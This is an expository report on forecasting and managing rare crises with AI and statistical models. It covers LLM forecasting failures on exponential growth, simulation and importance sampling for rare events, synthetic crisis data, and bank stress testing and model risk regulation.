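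AI progress gives a rough idea of how forecasters do when history is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, agrees that AI systems now match top people on traditional questions, but argues that the best human and AI forecasters alike have underestimated AI progress every year. One example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics) that year. Forecasters usually do best by starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little, but in a fast-changing field this may do worse than reasoning from a theory. Some of the experts think the misses need no explanation, because they are all connected and may amount to a single large one.

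Officials in a crisis also need conditional forecasts, such as how many people will fall ill if schools close. The institute tested AI systems on these about a year before the post, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

### Growth that suddenly stops

The closest thing to a test of crisis forecasting comes from the same institute. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested about 30 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then reverse. Epidemics, housing bubbles and runaway inflation behave this way.

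The cleanest experiment used 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. Each model received the first 60 values as unlabelled numbers and had to give a range of forecasts for up to 210 steps ahead. Researchers scored the whole range with the CRPS, the measure from the weather studies that counts errors at every possible value. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks tended to forecast worse. The rank correlation was −0.62, where −1 would mean that every step up in capability came with worse forecasts. On series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way, the correlation was +0.61, so more capable models tended to forecast better.

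The better models recognised the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their range but left the bottom unchanged. When cases fell, the top was far too high. Similarly, in D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic example, the early case counts fitted both a small peak and an enormous one. A more capable model can fit the early growth more precisely, but it still can't tell from those counts when the growth will end.

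The correlations between model capability and forecast accuracy were also negative on real data, at −0.54 for Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities after 2005, and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the growth broke, which favours their hypothesis. Their test on American measles is more convincing because it used all 1,339 usable state outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, severe or not. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). There was no such reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

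On simulated strategy games, more capable models did better by the Brier score, which grades yes-or-no forecasts (+0.45), but worse at long range by the CRPS, which grades forecasts of a quantity (−0.42). ForecastBench consists of yes-or-no questions, so its parity result is compatible with poor forecasts of how bad an epidemic will get. The institute plans to add questions that require a range as an answer.

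Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases but not others. When they were given the country and start date, the Covid-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of that improvement may come from recall, since those two facts identify a pandemic whose course the models had learned about. Naming the subject made no difference on hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

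These results compare language models only with one another, not with epidemiologists or simple statistical rules, so they don't show whether either would have done better. The models also had no access to news, whereas a real forecaster would know that a government was about to close schools. For a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, a forecast that is too high is often safer than one that is too low, but a forecast millions of times too high is useless.

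### Time-series foundation models in 2020

A time-series foundation model is a general model trained on a huge mix of numerical series instead of text. Users can apply it to a new series, such as a country's output, without further training. It has no access to the news, so any advantage in a crisis would have to come from training on many other series that changed abruptly.

The evidence from 2020 suggests that these models did about as well as older statistical methods. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well they forecast the size of price movements in 50 financial assets. It compared them with the standard Log-HAR model, which predicts tomorrow's movement from recent averages. With one exception, the foundation models that were less accurate than Log-HAR over the full sample were also less accurate both before and after 1 March 2020.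 So a lender or fund choosing a model before the pandemic would mostly have made the same choice afterwards. But the later period includes years of calmer trading, which dilute the crash's effect on the results.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports more favourable results. The Moirai family of models beat simple methods at forecasting economic growth at several forecast ranges and matched forecasts from large institutions. The paper describes the foundation models as broadly resilient through the Covid-19 shock, with small but systematic errors afterwards.

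*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) found that every model, old and new, forecast less accurately from 2020 to 2022 and struggled to beat a basic rule that extrapolates from recent values. The older econometric models made some large errors in the second half of 2020. The comparison leaves out forecasts made from March to June 2020 because the extreme values would have dominated the results. Excluding them is common in economics and sensible for ranking models in normal times, but it removes the months most relevant to how models perform in an unprecedented crisis.

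Leakage can also occur with numerical data. A foundation model released in 2024 may have trained on time series that include the 2020 collapse. Classical methods fitted only to earlier data lack this advantage, so a tie in a back-test may make the newer model look better than it is.

### Breaking news and falling markets

Access to news, supposedly the general model's main advantage, does seem to matter a great deal. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system of language-model agents that search the web, claims that the system matched superforecasters on questions that had already been resolved. In a separate live test, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing search made the system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. With search, it scored 0.100 on 64 live questions. If both figures come from the same test, it scored about 0.36 without search, worse than the 0.25 from answering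 50% every time. Without search, the model apparently made confident forecasts that were wrong. Search may also have supplied market prices to copy, so the gain may not all reflect a better understanding of events.

Search introduces its own errors, probably more often in a crisis. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that open web search exposes live forecasters to fabricated or poor evidence. Limiting search to vetted sources reduces that risk but can delay the information. Bot builders on Metaculus also report that their systems sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and answer with near certainty. Many of the winning builders cap how extreme a forecast can be, since one confident misreading can wipe out a season's gains.

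Good Judgment describes a related danger from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures markets swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have swung with the market, but no AI took part, and the firm, which chose the example, sells human forecasts. It also reports that in a more recent Financial Times back-test on Federal Reserve decisions, an AI system only matched the market and cited market-based trackers as its guide.

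Trading agents are language models that buy and sell on their own judgement. They face the same pressures with money at stake, but there is little good evidence on how they behave when markets fall. The survey cites trading systems whose stated confidence stayed high while their decisions lost money. Another survey, *The New Quant* (2025), notes that many studies report only accuracy or correlation, without trading costs or the worst losses, and calls for stress tests across different market conditions.

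A short test can easily mislead in either direction. An agent that keeps half its money in cash loses only 15% when shares fall by 30%, which looks like foresight, but it would also have missed half of the preceding rise. A fair test compares the agent with a fixed mix of shares and cash that carries the same average risk, during a fall that happened after the model's training cut-off. A model whose training text covers March 2020 might sell in February 2020 because it has already read about the crash.

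Profits on prediction markets are even weaker evidence. The Hindustan Times article mentions a company whose AI had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June, and a developer at another company who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was among the best in that market's history, and developers who lose money rarely get news coverage.

### Adapting to unfamiliar games

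ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the standard harness, the shared software that connects each model to the games.

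In March, AI models could barely begin to work out an unfamiliar game, but six months later one model could work out most of it. This is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what they have seen.

The benchmark does not test how a model would perform in a crisis. Each game is designed to be solvable, with fixed rules that a patient player can discover. The screen never shows false information, and a wrong move loses the player a few turns. In an epidemic or a war, people change their behaviour in response to what officials do, reports contradict each other, and officials cannot repeat a lockdown under the same conditions to learn how it works. There may also be no solution. A high score suggests that a model can learn new rules from clear feedback, which would be more useful in the later weeks of a crisis than on its first day.

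### General models supervising narrow ones

A general model could work alongside the narrow one instead of replacing it. It could monitor the news and signal when the narrow model should rely less on past data, adjust the narrow model's output, or override it. EDF's forecasters already did something like this by hand, since their best-performing filter needed a person to signal that a lockdown had started.

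Whether a supervisor helps depends mostly on its false alarms. Let q be the share of decisions made in crises, h the chance that the supervisor steps in when it should, and f the chance that it steps in on an ordinary day. If a justified intervention saves B and an unjustified one costs C, supervision pays when

q × h × B > (1 − q) × f × C

If crises are 1% of decisions and the supervisor catches 80% of them, it must raise false alarms on fewer than about 0.8% of ordinary days when B equals C. When B is ten times C, the limit rises to about 8%.

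In the invented lockdown example, signalling a change to the filter would cut the next day's error from about 7,600 MW to 1,600 MW. A false alarm makes the filter overreact to random noise, which raises its typical error the next day by about 28%. A grid operator could therefore accept many false alarms to catch one real lockdown. Signalling changes also suits a language model, because it involves noticing an announcement in the news rather than extrapolating a curve.

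Letting the general model replace the narrow model's forecast is riskier. If it extends an epidemic's growth the way Merrill and colleagues' better models did, it could override a cautious forecast with a far worse one and explain the change fluently.

Published work so far mostly combines general models with one another. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, uses a supervising agent to reconcile several others, and this beat a single agent on two rounds of ForecastBench. Language models tend to share errors, so combining them gives less protection than adding a method that works differently. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends removing or replacing the language model while keeping the rest of the system fixed, and comparing the whole system with classical methods and time-series foundation models.

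No study appears to have compared a narrow forecasting model on its own with the same model adjusted by a language model or by a human expert, over the same days of a live crisis. The Covid-19 lockdowns would have suited such a test well, but the language models of 2020 were too weak, and today's were trained on data that shows how the lockdowns ended. To run the test in the next crisis, researchers would need to have all three versions running before it starts and save each forecast as it is made.

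## Simulated and synthetic crisis data

When real crises are too rare to learn from, developers can try to generate synthetic data with a simulator or a generative model. They use these data to train a system on crises, to test it on crises, and to estimate how likely a crisis is. Tests only need events that could happen, since a car that drives into a simulated flood has a fault however rare such floods are. Training also depends on how common crises are in the data, because a model trained on too many may predict them too often. Estimating likelihood is the most demanding use, because the simulator has to produce crises as often as they occur in the real world, or at a rate that researchers can convert to the real one.

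### Drawing more often from the dangerous region

The obvious way to estimate a rare event's probability is to run a simulator many times and count. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the number of runs this takes. For an event with probability P and a typical relative error of δ,

N = 1 / (P × δ²)

Estimating the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event to within 10% takes a million simulation runs (1 / (0.0001 × 0.01)), and about 100 of them contain the event. If each run takes a minute, the full set takes nearly two years on one computer.

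Importance sampling avoids most of that waste. Researchers first choose a new distribution, q, that produces dangerous conditions more often than the true one, p. They run the simulator on N cases drawn from q. Then they weight each case in which the event occurs by its true probability divided by its sampled probability, and average:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(uᵢ) × p(uᵢ) / q(uᵢ)

Here I(uᵢ) is 1 if the event occurs in case uᵢ and 0 otherwise.

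Suppose river levels follow a bell curve, and water comes over a flood wall at 3.72 standard deviations above average, which happens one time in 10,000. Engineers could simulate floods more often by drawing levels from a bell curve of the same width centred on the top of the wall, so that about half the runs flood. A level just over the wall then gets a weight of about 1/1,000. A level one standard deviation higher gets about 1/42,000, because the shifted curve overrepresents it even more. With these weights, about 420 runs give the same accuracy as a million runs from the original curve.

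The reduction in runs depends on choosing q well. If the engineers centre the curve twice as far out, nearly every run floods, but a few runs near the top of the wall account for most of the weight, so the engineers need about 350,000 runs. Beck and Zuev warn that a badly chosen q can give a very poor estimate. A badly chosen q can also leave out one of the ways the event happens. If engineers sample only high rivers, they will miss floods caused by a gate that fails to close, and their estimate will be too low even if it looks precise.

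### Heatwaves from an AI-guided simulator

Weather involves many variables, so researchers can't shift it towards a heatwave by moving a single curve, as they can with a river level. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to steer PlaSim, a simplified physics-based global climate model, towards extreme heat over France or the US Midwest in the week beginning 1 August. They started 400 simulations on 2 July.

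During the second half of July, the researchers paused the simulations every five days. From the current state of each, a neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim output made 100 quick forecasts of the target week. The algorithm tended to copy simulations that were heading for heat and stop those that weren't. It gave each copy a smaller weight to keep the weighted average correct, and small random changes made the copies drift apart.

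| Method | Simulated summers | Result for week-long heatwaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 400 | Accurate up to about once in 50 years |
| Copying runs that are already hot | 400 | Levels off after about once in 100 years |
| Curve fitted to the hottest cases | 400 | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times as wide |
| Neural network alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events that happen every few decades |
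| Neural network guiding PlaSim | 400 | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |

The second method wrongly puts an upper limit on heatwave intensity, because today's temperature poorly predicts a heatwave two weeks away. In the fourth method, the network was too biased to estimate how often extremes occur, but its forecasts were good enough to rank the simulations and choose which to continue.

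The claim of accuracy for events as rare as once in 50,000 years needs some caution. Lancelin and colleagues checked their estimates against 50,000 plain simulations. By Beck and Zuev's formula, those simulations are accurate to within 10% only for events up to about as rare as once in 500 years. Their typical error is 45% for once-in-10,000-year events, and they contain about one once-in-50,000-year event. On most measures, the method reduced computing more than a hundredfold for once-in-10,000-year events, but on one measure for France the reduction peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 for the rarest heat. The study also does not show how closely PlaSim's extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

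Generative AI models of the climate are greatly reducing the computation needed to produce large samples. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes one that imitates a detailed global storm model using less than 1/300 of the computation. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports generating about 10 million samples solely as a reference for extremes in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

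Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a diffusion model climate emulator in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*. They steered the model towards states with a tropical cyclone in a chosen place, calculated how much more likely the steering had made each state, and divided by that factor to correct for it. This gave a smaller standard error than plain sampling, though the team calls the results early. The team also found that the number of cyclones varied between saved versions of the model, and reduced this variation by averaging versions. An estimate from a single version could therefore be wrong even if its standard error were small.

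Running a simulator more times reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulator itself. If the simulator gives an event odds of 1 in 10,000 when the real odds are 1 in 5,000, a million runs will give an estimate close to half the true risk. *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026) notes that extra samples from its climate generator can't correct errors in the generator or in the simulations that trained it. The researchers tested the generator by hiding one climate model's projections and predicting them from the others, a check that can't detect a bias that all the models share.

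### Training on simulated extremes

*Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release on Zhang and colleagues' study of record weather, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data first among its recommendations, but the study didn't test this. Lancelin's team also proposes using its simulated heatwaves as training data but didn't try it. The case for adding simulated extremes rests partly on the withheld-cyclone experiment, in which a model trained without strong storms could not forecast them. It is weaker for heat, because Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI ensembles did well on records without any simulated extremes.

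In electricity forecasting, Abubakkar and colleagues reduced errors on extreme cases by supplying physical knowledge through penalties in training instead of through simulated storms.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a generative model can produce storms worse than any in its training data. The model, StormGen, generates the rest of a storm from its first hours of rain. The researchers trained it on a decade of rainfall maps from southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave it the opening rain of each omitted storm and had it produce 32 extreme continuations. For a typical omitted storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

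That is evidence against the view that generative models can only recombine what they have seen, and it looks better than the cyclone result. But StormGen's task was easier, because the researchers told it to produce an extreme storm, while a forecaster has to work out from today's weather whether one is coming. The training data also still included long storms and intense storms, since the team removed only the most severe combinations of the two.

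Starting from one hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen generated storms with a median 24-hour total of 268 mm over two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The paper's abstract calls this a successful reconstruction, which is generous given that the median was 60% too high. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated storms are too long and too wet, and that their frequency needs calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. They didn't train a forecasting model on the storms, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would help.

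Some disease forecasting models are trained on simulated outbreaks. *Reservoir* (2026) is a large collection of them, and researchers know the true number of infections in each, as they never do in a real epidemic. Its developers report that public health agencies in several countries use Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on these outbreaks. That doesn't show that Mantis is accurate, but other results are encouraging. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) reports that a model trained partly on simulated outbreaks had smaller errors than its competitors on diseases it hadn't been fitted to. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), a general forecaster trained only on simulated series was competitive on real ones and sometimes beat models trained on real data, though the test covered ordinary forecasting rather than crises.

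Adding too many crises can make a model worse on ordinary days. Suppose crises make up a share s of the training data but only a share c of real cases. A model trained to estimate the probability of a crisis will then overstate it, and the correction is

true odds = model's odds × [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − s) / s]

If half the training cases are crises but the real share is 1%, a predicted crisis probability of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of about 8%. Developers can correct for this when they know the real share, but for crises they usually have to guess it.

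A loss of accuracy in ordinary conditions may still be worth accepting. Suppose simulated crises halve the invented system's crisis error rate, from 20% to 10%, but double its ordinary error rate, from 1% to 2%. Overall accuracy falls from 98.8% to 97.9%, but harm also falls, from 2,099 units to 1,198. If the improvement appears only in simulation and the real crisis error rate stays at 20%, harm instead rises to 2,198 units. The decision therefore depends on the real crisis error rate, which developers can't measure until a crisis happens.

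### Testing on invented emergencies

Testing is the least demanding use of simulation because a test case doesn't need a probability. The method in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) searches for small changes to an ordinary cyclone's starting conditions that would have made it extreme. For Hurricane Fiona of 2022, it found a nearby starting state that led to a storm like Hurricane Sandy. Emergency planners can rehearse for such a storm without knowing how often to expect it.

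Simulated cases can also show outcomes that a standard test misses. Tsao and colleagues took 39 past rainfall patterns around Houston, scaled each to 429 mm in 24 hours, and ran them through a model of two watersheds. In the middle 80% of cases, the peak flow ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres a second, depending only on where and when the rain fell. The uniform storm that engineers commonly design for produced about 4,600, near the bottom of that range.

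Self-driving car companies rely heavily on simulation because dangerous moments are rare on real roads. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes a project that trained the simulated vehicles around a test car on safety-critical moments only, so that the car met more of them in less time. The researchers drove a real automated vehicle among these simulated cars on test tracks and estimated that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The method's reliability depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, and the estimate measures the speed of testing, not any improvement in the car's driving.

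In February, Waymo (2026) announced a driving simulator that is a world model, a generative model that produces what a car's sensors would record as it moves through a scene. It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or replay a recorded drive with the car behaving differently, and the model generates matching camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. A spokeswoman told TTNews (2026) that older simulators were limited by the data cars had collected on the road, while this one could explore situations the fleet had never encountered.

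Waymo's announcement doesn't report any change in crash rates or in how the cars handle emergencies. About ten weeks later, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The incident shows that a company can simulate floods without having taught its cars what to do in one. It doesn't show that the simulator is useless, because Waymo may not have used it much by then, and the car had detected the water but continued. An outside test could compare two versions of the software, one trained with the generated scenes and one without, on real emergencies that were in neither version's training data.

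The simulated scenes may also be inaccurate. Genie 3 may have learned from many videos how a flooded street looks, but a scene can look convincing while its mechanics are wrong, including the depth at which a car stalls or floats. A car trained on such scenes might learn to handle the simulator's floods but not real ones.

### Generated market crashes

Banks and funds can simulate a crash by writing its rules themselves or by training a model to imitate past prices. *time2time* (2025) takes the first approach, simulating prices with a small daily drift, random variation and occasional jumps. To turn a calm market into a crash, it applies a severity factor that increases the variation, makes the drift more negative and adds rare downward jumps. Because the researchers choose the severity, these simulations can test how a model reacts to a crash but don't show how bad the next one will be.

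The second approach makes fewer assumptions, but it is limited by the shortage of data. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, point out that 30 years of daily returns amount to only about 7,500 observations, for thousands of companies at once. The worst 1% is 75 days, many of them probably from the same few crises. The paper separates the error in an estimate made from synthetic data into a part due to the limited number of generated samples and a part due to the limited number of original ones. Generating a million days almost eliminates the first part but doesn't reduce the second, so a risk manager would see a narrow margin of error around an estimate that is still wrong.

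Cetingoz and Lehalle also argue that standard generative models give the least weight to the features that matter most when building portfolios. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, often produce too little variety and weren't designed for rare events, according to *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026). Specialised versions are meant to fix this. The survey *Beyond the Norm* (2025) describes Tail-GAN, which learns to reproduce the size of a portfolio's worst losses, and recommends such tools for stress tests.

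There is little evidence that generated crashes improve decisions. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) trained a trading agent on crashes generated with an adjustable "crash intensity" and reports better results on real data. That test is informative about crashes only if the real data include one. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), which proposes a steadier way to estimate extreme losses, used market data from November 2019 for training and from the first week of December for testing, so it did not cover the crash of March 2020.

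A generated price path also usually leaves out the other traders, whose forced selling drove the losses of August 2007. A generator trained on prices can reproduce losses of that size without reproducing their cause. A fund that tested a new strategy on those paths would learn nothing about what happens when competitors adopt the same strategy.

### Larger storms and changed behaviour

Simulation works best when a crisis is a larger version of something researchers already understand. The equations of motion are the same at 48 °C as at 38 °C, and a river model can be run with more water than any river has carried so far. Simulation can also combine familiar conditions in new ways, such as a storm that is both long and intense. Simulations can still get details wrong. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) gives as its major limitation that the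 simulated weather must be close enough to real weather, and finds rain over periods shorter than a day especially difficult to simulate.

There are no such equations for people's behaviour. To simulate the spring of 2020 in advance, an electricity company would have had to guess how a whole country would live in lockdown. EDF's Saturday rule was a reasonable guess of this kind, but in the first month it did worse on its own than the adjustment based on data from Italy, which the crisis had already reached.

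Developers can make up for some of this by simulating many kinds of behaviour instead of one. Reservoir's simulator lets researchers vary the interventions in an outbreak, and a model trained on hundreds of possible public responses might recognise the real one sooner. The model would still be limited to responses that somebody had imagined, and an opponent in war has good reason to look for one outside that set.

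Some failures are easy to simulate once someone thinks to include the right part of the system. A world model generates what one car sees, so Waymo could have used one to simulate a thousand dark traffic lights without discovering that the staff answering the cars' requests would fall behind. A simple calculation comparing the number of requests with the number of staff would have shown this, but only if someone had asked what would happen when every light went out at once.

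## Stress testing and model risk management

Banking regulators require large banks to assess what would happen if many things went wrong at once, because banks' models have failed in past crises and will probably fail again. Model risk is the chance of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Some tools for managing it check whether a model still works, and others check whether the bank would survive if the model failed.

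### Counting breaches

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. If a bank's model puts its one-day VaR at $50 million with 99% confidence, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. To back-test the model, the bank counts the days when its loss exceeded the VaR calculated beforehand, over 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model produces 2.5 such days on average.

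The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorts the counts into three zones. The last two columns assume that breaches are independent.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Added to the capital multiplier | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 0.40–0.85 | 11% | 53% |
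| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

The multiplier scales the capital that a bank must hold against trading losses. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, it started at 3 and rose to 4 in the red zone, so a bank there needed about a third more capital. A correct model would land in the red zone in only one year in 4,000, so supervisors generally presume that a model there is faulty. But if losses exceed a model's limit twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone.

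The count of breaches ignores how large the losses were, and it treats ten breaches in two weeks the same as ten spread over a year. It is also slow to flag a model that fails in a crisis. Suppose a model breaches its limit on 0.5% of ordinary days and 30% of crisis days. In a year without a crisis, it has a 99% chance of a green result. In a year with 30 crisis days, it will average about ten breaches, enough for the red zone, but the bank will have taken most of the losses by then.

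Before the 2008 crisis, banks estimated value at risk (VaR) from the previous few years of prices, which were mostly calm. In 2008, several large banks, including UBS and Deutsche Bank, reported dozens of breaches, or days when losses exceeded VaR. In response, the Basel Committee required banks to also calculate stressed VaR from a year of severe market losses. Its later rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, but still check the models by counting VaR breaches, which is easier than testing expected shortfall directly.

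In March 2020 many banks had several breaches within weeks, and this time regulators softened the penalty. The EU allowed supervisors to ignore breaches from 2020 and 2021 unless a fault in the bank's model had caused them. Britain's regulator temporarily let banks offset the extra capital that breaches required. Regulators had good reason, since demanding more capital in a panic pushes banks to sell, just as borrowing forced funds to sell in August 2007. But under these rules, a model that failed in the pandemic because its data contained nothing similar could still count as sound.

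### Stress tests that start from ruin

In a stress test, the central bank specifies a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, without estimating how likely it is. It then calculates the losses the scenario would cause, or has the banks calculate them. A bank passes if its remaining capital stays above a set minimum. Holding more capital than the scenario requires also protects the bank against events the test didn't include.

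The UK's 2025 stress test included a severe global supply shock with a sharp rise in energy prices. A similar shock soon followed when the war with Iran began and oil rose more than 60% above its pre-war price. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the moves in energy and financial markets had not reached the levels in the test, and UK banks remained well capitalised. That supports the choice of scenario, although the 2022 energy crisis had made it an easy one to think of.

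A reverse stress test starts from ruin and looks for what would cause it. British regulators introduced the requirement after the 2008 crisis. If L(s) is the loss in scenario s and C is the bank's capital, the task is to find

the most likely s for which L(s) ≥ C

Suppose a bank has £16 billion of capital and loses £0.4 billion for each percentage point that house prices fall and £1 billion for each point that unemployment rises. Yearly changes in both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10 points for house prices and 2 for unemployment. If they move independently, the bank has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of losing all its capital in a year, and the most likely way for this to happen is a 32-point fall in house prices with a 3.2-point rise in unemployment. If falls in house prices tend to come with rises in unemployment (a correlation of 0.7), the chance rises to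 about 1 in 480, and the most likely scenario is a 28-point fall with a 4.9-point rise.

The correlation makes ruin twelve times as likely, even though neither risk has grown on its own. In ordinary years the correlation may look weak, which is why the Bank of England's committee wants firms to include "a breakdown in historical correlations" in their stress tests. But the calculation covers only the causes the bank put into L(s). Regulators therefore also want managers to start from a failure, such as customers withdrawing their money, and work backwards through anything that might cause it.

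Testing one bank at a time misses the forced selling that makes a panic worse. The Bank of England has therefore begun running system-wide exploratory scenarios. Banks, funds and other investors report how they would respond to a shock, and the Bank studies how those responses would interact. The second scenario, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027.

### Validation, challengers and manual adjustments

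Before a bank uses a model, people who didn't build it should try to find its faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this "effective challenge" and says reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. They examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change.

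The guidance also tells banks to assess their models together, because several may depend on the same data, assumptions or methods and fail at the same time, a problem known as common-mode failure. A bank could approve fifty models one at a time even though all of them assume house prices never fall nationwide.

A challenger model is a second model that runs on the same cases as the one in use, usually without making decisions. The bank can switch to the challenger if it does better. Even if the main model still does better, a shrinking gap between the two can be a warning. When France locked down, for example, EDF's electricity model lost most of its lead over a simple statistical method. An operator running both could have taken that as a sign that the relationships the main model had learned no longer held.

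When staff know that a model is wrong but can't yet fix it, they sometimes adjust its output by hand, which banks call an overlay or a post-model adjustment. An extreme case came in April 2020, when US unemployment reached almost 15%, well above the 10% peak in the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for that year. Credit models that linked unemployment to missed loan payments implied far more defaults than occurred, because governments were paying wages or sending people money and banks were letting borrowers postpone payments.

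Suppose a model predicts that 1% of borrowers default when unemployment is 4%, plus half a percentage point for each further point of unemployment. At 14% unemployment, it predicts that 6% default. If staff judge that government support will prevent 60% of the increase, they lower the forecast to 3%. Like the manual corrections to electricity forecasts, this adjustment is quick but depends on a guess, and managers may be tempted to guess in whichever direction suits the bank's profits.

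The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends comparing expert judgements with outcomes too. That requires the bank to save the original forecast beside the adjusted one.

### American and British rules

For fifteen years the main US guidance on these practices was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which is looser. The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe or illegal practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If a bank urgently needs a model, it may use it before validation is complete, provided that the bank considers limits on its use or monitors it more closely. That provision is likely to matter more in a crisis than most of the others.

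SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning, such as a neural network that scores loan applicants, but not generative AI or AI agents. The agencies excluded these systems because they are new and changing rapidly. A bank that used an agent to decide on loans would have to work out the right controls from its general risk-management practices. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in a notice about the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future".

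Leaving these systems out avoids rules that would soon be obsolete, but it leaves the least understood models with the least specific guidance. The principles would arguably still apply, because reviewers can compare an agent's decisions with outcomes without understanding how it reached them, though this works less well when the supplier can change the agent overnight.

The British equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they are flawed. The last principle includes expectations for manual adjustments. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and the regulator asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems, which SR 26-2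 leaves out of its definition of a model.

How SS1/23 applies to chatbots is still under discussion. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting at which industry members discussed what it requires for prompts and for the parts of a system that look up documents. The members also noted that suppliers often change their models at short notice. A bank that validates a model in March could therefore be using a different, unvalidated one in April.

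Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful evidence about rare crises because they are more common than disasters.

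### The Bank of England's work on AI herding

In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was running scenario analyses and simulations of AI risks, and rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see". CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the tests would focus on herding, in which many AI agents sell together and make a fall in prices worse.

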